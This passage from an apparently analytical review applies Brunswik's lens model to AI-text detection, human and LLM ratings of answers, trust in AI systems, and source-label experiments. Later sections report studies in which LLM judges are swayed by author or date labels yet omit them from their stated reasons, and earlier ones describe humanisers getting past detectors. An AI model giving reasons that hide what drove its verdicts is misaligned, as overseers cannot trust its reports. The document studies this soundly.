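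Paraphrasing had this kind of uneven effect in Russell and colleagues' third set. Rewriting each sentence changes which words follow which, and the two detectors that measure predictability caught just over half of the paraphrased articles. Paraphrasing barely affected the readers or Pangram. The readers mentioned AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations for paraphrased articles and 69.8% for ordinary GPT-4o articles, so paraphrasing may have made that cue more valid. GPT-4o did the paraphrasing, so it could have added more of the words it overuses.

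The humanised set partly tests the readers' stated reasons. Russell and colleagues paid the readers to list their cues, compiled the lists into the guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past someone who followed it. If the readers had used only the listed cues, and o1-pro had removed them all, the readers would have been guessing. Four of the five still caught at least 87% of these articles. But o1-pro had not removed every listed cue, since vocabulary still came up in 42% of the correct explanations. The result therefore doesn't show how much the readers relied on unlisted cues and how much on listed ones that remained.

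Reader 3 took contractions and slang as signs of human writing, but o1-pro used both freely, which reversed their validity as cues. Reader 3 had caught 93% of the paraphrased articles but caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the humanised ones. Reader 2 had a similar problem with Claude. This reader relied heavily on stock vocabulary but had never used Claude and did not know which words it tends to use. On the Claude set, Reader 2 missed 20% of the AI articles and judged 30% of the human-written ones to be AI-generated.

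Trained detectors can face the same difficulty when a new model appears. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They set every detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the version they were tested on typically caught 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions usually did well, but they caught 27% of GPT-5's rewrites and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta.

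These failures were related to changes in vocabulary. Nakajima and Mizuno compared each pair of versions and found that the more their word frequencies differed, the worse detectors trained on one version tended to work on the other (rank correlation −.85). A single detector trained on all 23 versions still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, possibly because no one set of weights suits every version. Running 23 separate detectors together caught nearly everything but flagged 12% of the human abstracts. Pangram, which they tested separately, flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts and missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

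Studies of commercial humanisers have given conflicting results. When Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still missed few. Karr and colleagues used Undetectable AI on their abstracts, and both detectors missed at least 96% of the AI rewrites. A detector that catches text from one humaniser can evidently miss text from another, though the two studies also used different texts and possibly different versions of the detectors.

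The humanised abstracts had fewer long words (14% of all words, down from 18%) and less academic vocabulary. This fits the idea that the detectors rely on such words, but the humaniser also changed many other things. The correlation between the two detectors' scores fell too, from .74 to .19 for the recent abstracts, but this could have happened even if the detectors still used the same cues. Pangram's average score was now below .05, and having nearly all scores close to zero tends to lower the correlation.

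### Do experienced readers use cues that detectors miss?

Russell and colleagues suggest that people may have an advantage with cues such as originality and tone, which are hard for software to assess. The accuracy figures support an advantage only over the weaker detectors. On the humanised articles, four readers caught 87% to 100%, while GPTZero caught 47% and Binoculars 7%. The readers must have used something that these detectors lacked or gave too little weight. That could have been originality, but it could equally have been quotations or the frequent use of titles such as "Dr." in the humanised articles.

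The readers had no such advantage over Pangram. Their vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles and Pangram's version for humanised text was wrong on five others, so the two gave the same verdict on 294. These accuracy figures can't show whether the readers and Pangram used the same cues. The readers may well have noticed originality while Pangram responded to something else.

A full decomposition needs each judge's verdicts on the same texts, the true authorship, and measurements of the cues. Russell and colleagues have released their annotations, so other researchers could measure the cues in the articles and fit the regressions. The readers' vote would be a poor choice of judge because it is almost always right. If a judge is always right, its verdicts are identical to the criterion, so both regressions give the same weights. G is then 1, and so is C if the cues leave anything unexplained,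 no matter how the judge reached its verdicts. The vote's achievement of .99 is close enough to have nearly the same effect. The individual readers' confidence ratings and the detectors' continuous scores would be more informative, but 300 articles are still few for estimating the weights of many overlapping cues.

The profiles that Jakesch and colleagues used are more promising in this respect. The public data include the true source, people's verdicts and the measured features for 7,000 profiles, and lack only a detector's scores. Running a detector on the profiles would give its R_M and its matching index with the human readers, on texts that people often misjudge. The cue validities would still be those of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so a comparison for current models would need new profiles and new readers.

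## Ratings of answers and systems that have no agreed correct score

There is usually no fact about which of two answers to a question is better, or whether a chatbot is too cautious, as there is about who wrote a profile. Without such a fact to serve as the criterion, cue validity, achievement (r_a), environmental predictability (R_e) and the judge's match with the truth have no meaning. Researchers can still estimate cue utilisations and judge consistency (R_s), which are on the judge's side of the model, and compare two judges by G_HM and C_HM.

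Psychologists sometimes study only this half of the lens by choice. *Visual cues that predict intuitive risk perception in the case of HIV* relates visible cues to judgments of how likely people were to have HIV, but not to whether they had it. Preferences have no correct score to leave out, so the analysis alone can't show that people give a cue the wrong weight. For example, people who prefer long answers may be falling for padding, or the long answers may tell them more.

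### What people reward in an answer

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset that other researchers collected in late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important it was to them that an AI's answers were, for example, factual, safe or creative. Each then held about six conversations. At the start of each conversation, up to four language models from a pool of 21 answered the same message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The reanalysis covers 29,347 answers.

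Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were *text proxies* for attributes in the survey. For example, the density of numbers and capitalised words stood in for factual content. The other five measured things the survey did not cover: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise of the user, and the language of refusals and disclaimers. The regression compared answers to the same message, so a generous participant or an easy question could not distort the weights. It also controlled for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position on the screen. The table shows how many points a rating changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation.

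| Feature | In the survey? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Proxy for helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Proxy for good writing | +1.58 |
| Caution markers | Proxy for safety | +0.05 |

The five features outside the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven proxies did. All twelve, together with the model's identity and the answer's screen position, explained 25.6% of the variation among answers to the same message (an R_s of about .51). Model identity and screen position alone explained 19.5%. A model's identity stands in for everything its answers have in common, so part of that 19.5% probably comes from cues nobody measured.

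The weights also depended on the request. Length earned 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics, and refusals cost 1.18 points less.

After each conversation, participants rated the answer they had liked best on the same attributes as in the survey. These ratings add a middle layer to the lens, like the rated voice qualities in the study by Bänziger and colleagues. Participants rated longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with lists as more helpful. The proxy for factual content was almost unrelated to how factual they rated an answer. People may judge how informative an answer is by its length. But all these associations were weak (.09 or less in standard units), and people who already liked an answer may have rated it highly on everything.

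### Stated priorities against captured weights

Lens model researchers test self-insight by comparing the weights a judge reports with the weights estimated from the judge's verdicts. Chen and colleagues asked whether people who called an attribute important also rewarded it more. Many participants had called nearly every attribute important, so the researchers measured each attribute's importance relative to the same person's other importance ratings.

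The result depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the attribute. They used the text proxy, a *lens composite* (the combination of all twelve features that best predicts how other participants perceived the attribute) and a *profile* (other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the answer). If someone rated an attribute one standard deviation more important than their own average, their weight on it was higher by 0.08 points with the proxy (indistinguishable from zero), 0.42 with the composite and 0.93 with the profile. When the researchers paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average difference in weight was −0.06, so the link is specific to the attribute named.

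The profiles suggest that people know something about what they value but describe it in terms of what they perceive, which the text proxies capture badly. With the proxies alone, the researchers might have concluded that people don't know what they value. But the profiles also have an advantage because they average over many raters, which reduces noise, and describe a whole model rather than one answer. The composites, meanwhile, predicted new participants' perceptions poorly (correlations of .01 to .12). The study cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that a gap between stated and captured weights may come from the researchers' measures.

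People's requests predicted how much weight they gave length, but their relative priorities did not. A keyword search of their written feedback found that 7% had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. Extrapolating the estimate to someone who asked for them every time implies no reward for length. The link also held when the researchers used only earlier conversations. The search caught only about a fifth of such requests, so the strength of the link is uncertain. Still, a request for a shorter answer is directly about the cue, unlike a preference for "factual" answers.

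Participants also rated their reasons for choosing an answer. These reasons closely followed how they had perceived the attribute (.55) but hardly followed the matching text proxy (.03) or length (.05). The .55 may be too high because participants rated perceptions and reasons in the same questionnaire, in similar words. Length had the largest weight of any feature, so anyone who audits ratings by asking for reasons could miss features that strongly influenced them.

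People differ in how much they reward length. The average weight on length was .23, with a standard deviation of .17 across people, both in units of each person's own rating spread. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. But six conversations per person are too few to identify those people. When Chen and colleagues estimated weights from two random halves of each person's conversations, the two estimates correlated at only about .02. In simulations with real differences of the estimated size, the correlation was no higher than .04.

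For the same reason, information about the person hardly helped to predict their ratings. A model fitted to everyone put two answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a more flexible model for everyone raised it by 1.11.

### What language model judges reward

A language model can give far more verdicts than a volunteer, which makes it easier to estimate how much weight it gives each cue. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language models which answer was better in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. They also asked every model which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, verbosity and factual accuracy. They asked each attribute question twice, with the answers in opposite orders, which took 182.7 million calls.

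The design separates *perception*, which answer a judge finds clearer or more detailed, from *prioritization*, how much each attribute counts towards the verdict. In lens model terms, the attributes are cues that each judge rates for itself, and prioritization is the set of captured weights. In one pair, two plans for exercising at home, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better. All of them found one plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful. They seem to have disagreed about which quality mattered more.

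Cao and colleagues use the term *hidden consensus* for their finding that when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two small models that usually picked whichever answer came second. It also counts a comparison only if each judge picked the same answer in both presentation orders, which happened in 22% of cases. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement falls to 69.5%.

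The researchers collected each overall verdict only once, so they could not filter out unstable verdicts in the same way. With single readings for both, judges agreed on 76.5% of attribute comparisons and 76.7% of winners, so the higher agreement on attributes disappeared. When "no clear difference" also counted as an answer, judges agreed less about attributes than about winners (a kappa of about .43, compared with .49). The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that judges mostly agree about the differences they can detect reliably.

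Agreement also varied by attribute. Judges who chose different winners agreed 96% of the time on which answer was more verbose, but only 66% on which had the correct final answer and 64% on which was more factually accurate. All 19 judges gave correctness a positive weight, so some disagreements about the winner may be disagreements about which answer is correct, a question that does have a criterion.

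To capture the weights, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each judge's verdicts:

Pr(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here dₖ is 1 if the judge found more of attribute k in answer A, −1 if it found more in answer B, and 0 if its readings were unclear or inconsistent. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and b allows for a bias towards one position. The regressions predicted about 82% of verdicts.

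These attribute ratings could be circular, because a judge that prefers an answer may also rate it as clearer. The researchers therefore refitted the regressions using the majority's rating of each attribute instead of the judge's own. The weights of two judges then correlated at .575 on average, but each judge's weights had a reliability of at least .87, so the differences between judges are mostly real. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

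Many of the 87 attributes overlap, such as verbosity, elaboration and level of detail, so different weights need not lead to different verdicts. Cao and colleagues do not report a matching index between judges, but one of their tests gives an idea of it. When they replaced each judge's weights with those of one judge, Qwen3.5-27B, the share of verdicts they could predict fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%. When they instead kept the weights and replaced the attribute readings, it fell to 73.9%. They caution that the two replacements are not of equal size, so the test does not show whether perception or prioritization matters more. But it suggests that the judges' policies are more alike than the correlation of .575 between their weights implies.

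Another test was limited to cases in which two judges had both read at least 20 attributes consistently and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. They could have weighted the attributes differently, but the disagreement could also come from chance variation in the verdicts or from attributes that only one judge had read consistently.

### Fitting a judge to someone else's labels

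The datasets came with reference labels that mark the better answer. Depending on the dataset, the labels came from people, an AI or a benchmark. Cao and colleagues used these labels in place of a criterion. They kept each judge's attribute readings and fitted new weights to each dataset's labels. On pairs left out of the fitting, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one dataset in which style differences largely reveal the label reduced the gain to 3.99 percentage points.

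The judges' original weights were not necessarily wrong. Choosing the more verbose answer matched 79% of the labels in Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI, but only 27% in a benchmark called PPE Best-of-K, so no single weight on verbosity could suit both. Part of the gain may also come from something other than better weights, because reweighting combines 174 attribute readings for each pair by a fixed formula, whereas the judge's own verdict is a single response. A regression fitted to a person's judgments can outperform that person for a similar reason.

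Telling a judge what to value is less direct than setting its weights. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a list of the six attributes that mattered most for the labels, and accuracy rose for all four. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but its captured weights became less similar to those fitted to the labels (the cosine fell from .59 to .54). A user who writes such a list therefore can't assume that the judge weights the attributes accordingly, even if its verdicts improve.

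Seven people also judged 23 pairs in the study and answered two or three attribute questions about each. On the 21 pairs that the models had disagreed about, people agreed on 57.6% of winners and 92.8% of attributes. On the two control pairs, they all agreed on the winner but agreed on only 84.7% of attributes. These figures show that people can agree on attributes while disagreeing on winners. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers had picked pairs with easily visible differences. There were also too few pairs to estimate anyone's weights.

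The human weights from PRISM and the machine weights from *JudgeProfile* can't be compared, because they come from different answers and different kinds of cue. Researchers could ask language models to rate the PRISM answers and fit the same twelve features to those ratings. They could then calculate G_HM and C_HM for preferences and see whether length carries more weight in the machine ratings than in the human ones.

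### From single answers to whole systems

Someone who chooses a chatbot judges a system from many answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* allows a comparison between ratings of single answers and ratings of whole systems. In that study, 151 people and three language model judges rated the same 300 responses for five traits. The first column of figures below gives the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely the human and machine ratings of single responses agree. The second gives the ordinary correlation between the average human and machine ratings of the 25 models.

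| Trait | Single responses | Model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (cautious, tends to refuse) | .51 | .78 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, offers) | .45 | .53 |
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | .42 | .62 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | .16 | .57 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | .12 | .38 |

The gap remains when ordinary correlations are used for single responses as well (.14 for deference, for instance). Noise explains much of it, since a single response had about three human ratings, while a model's average rested on a median of 37. The researchers also chose the 300 responses to cover the whole range of machine scores, which raised agreement. When they averaged the machine ratings over all 2,500 responses in the study, the correlation for guardedness across models was .63 instead of .78. The low figures for deference may be due more to the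 trait than to the people and machines rating it, since the three language models hardly agreed with one another about it either.

Even without noise, a judge can use a cue differently at the level of single answers and the level of models. Suppose models account for 20% of the variation in length and prompts for the rest, and every model receives the same prompts. Readers allow for prompts that need a long answer, so they call a model verbose only if it typically writes more than other models. Suppose also that a model's typical length accounts for 30% of the variation in the ratings of single answers, and the rest is noise. Length then correlates with the ratings at .24 across answers, but at .95 across models once the ratings are averaged over 20 prompts. Conversely, if all models write equally long answers on average, length can't explain any difference between their average ratings,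 however strongly it affects the rating of each answer.

The PRISM results may partly reflect such a difference. The text proxies describe single answers, while the profiles, which people's priorities did predict, describe models.

In the psychometric study, models' average word count correlated at .87 with machine ratings of their verbosity and at .44 with human ratings. The study concludes that people give length only moderate weight. But the average human ratings were noisy, with an estimated reliability of .31, which limits any correlation with them to about .56. Correcting for this noise raises .44 to .79, so most of the gap may come from having too few human ratings. With only 25 models, both the correlation and the correction are imprecise.

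For responsiveness, the study found that human and machine ratings correlated at .59 across models. After the researchers removed from the ratings everything that average length, formatting and exclamation marks could predict, the correlation was .58. People and machines must therefore agree about something other than these three cues. The second correlation is in effect a value of C_HM, which few studies of people and machines report.

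The models had also described their own behaviour in a questionnaire. Their self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated at .53 with the machine ratings but at only .18 with the human ones, and controlling for the same three cues did not remove the difference. Language models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like that people do not. The evidence is slight, since the difference between the correlations rests on one test with a p-value of .042. Researchers who checked the questionnaire only against machine ratings would have thought it far more valid than if they had checked it against human ratings.

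### Judging whether a system deserves trust

Users often have to judge a system's trustworthiness, which they cannot observe directly. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) base their *trustworthiness assessment model* on Brunswik's lens and on the psychologist David Funder's related account of how people judge one another's personalities. In their model, a system has an actual trustworthiness, and a user forms a perceived trustworthiness from cues. In an earlier version, which the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) summarises, the accuracy of the user's assessment depended on the cues' ecological validity, Brunswik's own term.

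In the newer model, accuracy depends on whether cues are relevant and available, and on whether the user detects and utilises them. Relevance corresponds to cue validity in the lens model. If a hospital buys a diagnostic program, the program's error rate on similar patients is relevant, but it is available only if someone has published it. A physician then has to notice the figure and take it into account. A regression cannot distinguish failures of detection, which call for a better display, from failures of utilisation, which call for training. The error rate gets a weight of zero whether the physician never saw it or saw it and ignored it.

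The criterion itself can differ between users. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes actual trustworthiness in this model as the fit between a system's characteristics and an individual's standards. A chatbot that stores every conversation may meet the standards of someone who wants continuity and fail those of someone who wants privacy. A cue such as a notice that the chatbot remembers past chats would then be a good sign for the first user and a bad sign for the second, and their opposite verdicts could both be right.

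In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues found that people varied in how they assessed medical agents built on language models. They traced the differences to factors such as people's standards, their naive theories, and how they detected and used cues. An audit that collected only trust ratings would not show whether people differed in their standards, and so in the criteria they applied, or in the weights they gave to cues.

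Schlicker and colleagues' model also has a social level, where one party's judgment becomes a cue for another. For example, a certifier examines a system and issues a label, and users who cannot examine the system themselves rely on that label. Those users will agree with one another whether or not the certifier was right. If researchers leave the label out of their list of cues, this will show up as unmodelled agreement, C, and may look like independent insight.

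Developers choose many of the cues that users see, so they can raise trust without improving the system. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, argue that people often process such cues through mental shortcuts, especially when they lack the time or knowledge to assess the system carefully. They cite a survey of 2,500 people in which people judging websites mentioned the look of the design more often than any other cue. They propose, among other things, favouring *expensive* cues, which take resources to display. If faking a cue would take more resources than it is worth to an untrustworthy developer, the cue stays valid even after everyone has learned to rely on it.

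These accounts identify the quantities that matter but do not estimate them. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics, still lists how users detect and use trust cues as future work. Estimates would be easier for specific properties than for trustworthiness as a whole. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) extends the model to users' perceptions of a chatbot's privacy and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Researchers can measure how often a chatbot hallucinates, so achievement would be defined for users' judgments of that property.

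Researchers would also have to decide whether to measure the user's judgment by ratings or by behaviour, because a cue can have a different weight for each. *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, for example, asks whether a mathematical guarantee about an automated investment adviser could change how people invest without changing how much they say they trust it.

Having too few systems is also a problem, because each system counts as only one item. A regression on a couple of dozen items partly fits noise, so researchers need either many more systems or several versions of one system that differ in a single cue.

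## Experiments that change one cue at a time

A regression weight shows how a judge's verdicts vary with a cue across a set of items, but not whether changing the cue would change the verdict on an item. Suppose a judge rewards examples and ignores length, but longer answers tend to contain more examples (a correlation of .6). If examples have a weight of .5 and researchers measure only length, the regression gives length a weight of .6 × .5 = .30. But cutting filler from a long answer while keeping its examples would not change the judge's score.

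Adding examples to a regression doesn't account for cues that researchers haven't thought of. An experiment avoids this problem by changing one cue and holding the rest of the item fixed. The cue's causal weight is the average difference between the verdicts on the two versions of each item.

The two kinds of weight can differ sharply. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines why two Gemma models, used as judges, gave the same texts different scores. Of the observable features, length and style correlated most strongly with the gap. The researchers then took the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps and had another model either shorten them by about a third or remove their hedging and emphasis. These edits changed the size of the gap by only .02 and .04 standard deviations on average, and the data exclude changes much larger than .2. The gaps were not noise, because rescoring the unedited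 texts reproduced them with a correlation of .93. Length and style therefore predicted which texts the judges would score differently, but did not cause the difference. This result covers only the gap between the judges, so shortening a text could still have moved both scores by the same amount.

### One source label, shown to people and models

A source label is an easy cue to manipulate because it is separate from the text. Most experiments with AI labels have used only human-made items, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out, so they could not compare the effect of the label with that of the true source. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied both the label and the true source, and gave people and language models the same task.

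Researchers took 150 health questions that human professionals had answered and had GPT-4o write answers of similar length and format. The human and GPT-4o answers each appeared under both the human and AI labels, so the label had no validity as a cue to the true author. Each of 40 people rated 12 answers on several five-point scales, such as credibility and reliability, and nobody saw the same answer under both labels. The table gives the average trust scores.

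| True author | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People trusted an answer more when it carried the human label, by .11 or .14 points. They also trusted GPT-4o's answers more, by over .2 points under either label. Sun and colleagues describe this second effect as the smaller one, but it is larger in their own averages. Converted to correlations, the effect on trust is about .10 for the label and about .18 for the true author, so something in the answers themselves mattered more than the label.

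All eight language model judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also gave higher ratings under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. All eight preferred GPT-4o's answers too. The researchers also gave six open-weight models a meaningless tag in place of the label. Ratings with the tag were closer to those for the human label than to those for the AI label. For these models, the effect seems to be mostly a penalty for the AI label rather than a bonus for the human one. People did not see the tag, so we don't know whether this is true of them.

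The study did not check whether the answers were medically correct, so authorship is its only criterion for judging whether the penalty is a mistake. A reader who has often seen AI give bad health advice might sensibly trust an AI-labelled answer less. But the trust score also averaged in ratings of clarity and readability, and a label cannot change how clear or readable an answer is.

The effect of a label may also depend on what else readers expect to see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which attributing Airbnb profiles to an AI lowered trust only when readers believed the set mixed human and AI profiles. Humans had in fact written all the profiles. A label's causal weight, like a regression weight, is specific to the judge and the setting.

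### What gaze and attention can prove

Sun and colleagues also tracked people's eyes and found that they looked at the label more often when it was a human label, and at the answer more often when it had an AI label. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports the same pattern for the label. One interpretation is that people use a human label as a shortcut but read more carefully when they see an AI label.

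Gaze can help show whether a person detected the cue, since someone who never looked at the label probably did not use it. But looking at a label for longer does not mean giving it more weight. Two words take only a glance to read, and people may look again because they doubt the label. The effect on trust is also a difference in trust between two labels, so it can't be attributed to the label that people looked at more.

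For the models, the researchers measured *attention*, the weights with which a language model combines information from different parts of its input. They took these weights from the last layer of six open-weight models, at the point where the model gives its rating, and compared the label with the answer:

log ratio = log (attention per label token / attention per answer token)

A token is a word or part of a word. The log ratio was above zero for every model and larger under the human label, which resembles the pattern in people's gaze. However, dividing by the number of tokens raises the values for short passages. If a 10-token label receives 5% of the attention and a 200-token answer receives 50%, the log ratio is positive (.69), although the answer receives ten times as much attention in total.

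The meaningless tag often drew more attention than either real label, yet ratings stayed close to those for the human label, which is a better reason not to equate attention with influence. Attention in the last layer may also be a poor measure of influence because earlier layers may already have carried information about the label to other positions. Sun and colleagues call gaze and attention correlates, not causal explanations, and suggest removing the label's tokens to see whether attention and ratings change together. Researchers can also intervene directly on a model's internal states.

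The third internal measure was the uncertainty of the verdict. For each rating, the researchers calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities for the five possible scores:

E = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one score and highest when all five are equally likely. It was generally higher under the AI label, but this may be a result of the lower ratings rather than a sign that the label made the model less certain. Suppose a model gives a score of 4 a probability of .9 and a score of 3 a probability of .1. If the AI label changes these to .6 and .4, the expected rating falls from 3.9 to 3.6 and entropy rises from .33 to .67, because the new rating is farther from a whole number. The results for the tag fit this explanation, since both ratings and entropy were close to those for the human label.

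### When the label moves people but hardly moves models

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Label Over Logic?*, another experiment with people and models. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a false dilemma. Each person saw either the same source label on every comment or no labels. People had actually written all the comments with AI assistance.

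Without a label, people rated fallacious comments 2.40 out of 5 on average. The AI label hardly changed this (2.53), but the human label raised it to 3.35, and a label for a human with AI assistance raised it to 3.37. Ratings of sound comments were similar under every label, at about 3.84. The human label therefore cut the gap between ratings of sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. The criterion in this experiment is whether a comment contains a fallacy, and the human label made people worse at inferring it. A regression with a single weight for the label would not show that it mattered only for fallacious comments.

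GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels. The label had a small overall effect on their ratings, but no two labels produced significantly different ratings after correction for multiple comparisons. The label did not affect how well the models distinguished sound comments from fallacious ones.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The question the judges were asked may matter more. It can be reasonable to consider the author when deciding whether to trust health advice, but not when deciding whether a conclusion follows. If the question does explain the difference, these models distinguished between the two questions better than people did. The studies also differ in their topics and instructions, so only an experiment that asked judges both questions about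 the same texts could show whether the question is responsible.

### Labels that judges follow but do not mention

Two experiments on language model judges compare the effect of a label with the reasons the judge gives. In the first, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between two answers in 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. The answers in each pair carried different labels, which the researchers then swapped. They report how much the swap changed how often the judge chose the first answer.

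GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72% of pairs when its label gave the date as 2025 and the other's as 1950, and in 42% when the dates were reversed. That is a shift of 30 points. For Gemini the shift was 16 points, and for stories the shifts were 16 and 4. The source labels gave smaller shifts on the explanations:

| Labels compared | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
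|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges prefer experts to humans, humans to language models, and language models to unknown sources. The preference for humans over language models is well supported for stories, but the evidence for the other two is weaker. The researchers never compared the expert label directly with the human one, and only GPT-4o saw the expert label. On 100 pairs, a shift of five points or less cannot be statistically significant, even if every changed verdict went in the same direction, so the preference for language models over unknown sources rests on four small shifts being in the same direction.

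The shift is also a net figure. If 25 verdicts change in favour of the newer label and 15 in favour of the older one, the shift is 10, even though 40 verdicts changed. The swap also cancels out some effects of the labels completely. Averaged over both arrangements, Gemini chose the first story in 82% of pairs with human and unknown labels, but in only 55.5% of pairs with language model and unknown labels. The choice of labels apparently changed how strongly Gemini favoured whichever story came first, and the reported shifts leave this out.

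Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its reasons. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. The table gives the shifts for stories and, in brackets, the percentage of reasons that mentioned the label.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
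|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0) | 16 (0) | 8 (1.5) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1) | 7 (0) | 19 (3) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0) | 45 (1.5) | 35 (6.5) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5) | 25 (0) | 74 (13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0) | 25 (0) | 65 (1.5) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0) | 11 (0) | 46 (5.5) |

The judges also favoured authors labelled as old, but gender and ethnicity had small and inconsistent effects. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

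Even a candid judge would not mention the label every time, because many of its verdicts would be the same without it. When swapping the labels reverses a verdict, the label must have changed at least one of the two verdicts on that pair. Claude 3 Haiku's shift of 71 points therefore means that the dates changed at least 35% of its verdicts on stories, yet it never mentioned them. For a judge with a shift of 6 points, the minimum is only 3%, so never mentioning the label is much weaker evidence that it lacks candor. The prompt for the explanations also told judges to consider correctness and clarity and to explain briefly why the chosen answer was better, which gave them little reason to discuss the author.

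Some judges mentioned labels that had little or no effect on their choices. On the explanations, Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons and Gemma 3 in 25%, although swapping the ethnicities shifted their choices by only −3 and 0 points. An audit based on stated reasons would have flagged these two judges for ethnicity and missed Claude 3 Haiku's preference for recent dates.

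### Recognising a cue without being moved by it

A judge may ignore a cue because it has not understood it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this possibility with 500 invented scenarios and 13 models. In one test, two sources disagree about a fact. One source's earlier reports were right seven times out of eight and the other's four times out of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim the evidence supported. They then exchanged the two records and measured how far the choices changed:

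shift = Pr(chooses B | B's source has the better record) − Pr(chooses B | A's source has the better record)

The table covers the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. It also shows the effects of the reports' order and of whether the reports came from independent evidence. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and those for order give the size of the effect but not its direction.

| Model | Recognised the better record | Effect of the record | Effect of independence | Effect of order |
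|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

All six models could nearly always identify the better source, but the effect on their choices ranged from none to a complete reversal. Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these choices. Still, if the sources differ only in their records, the best way to be right is to always side with the better one, which would give a shift of 100. When a trusted record settled the disputed fact, all six models were right at least 96% of the time, so testing accuracy on settled facts would hardly have distinguished them.

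Even a causal weight can change with the comparison and the prompt. Independence had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol in the test above, but it had a 42-point effect when the researchers compared two speakers who relied on the same evidence with two who had separate evidence. Restating the relevant facts in the prompt raised the effect of the record on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to 26 across all 500 scenarios. Organising the facts by source made no further difference, but adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64. The record had hardly any effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B under any prompt.

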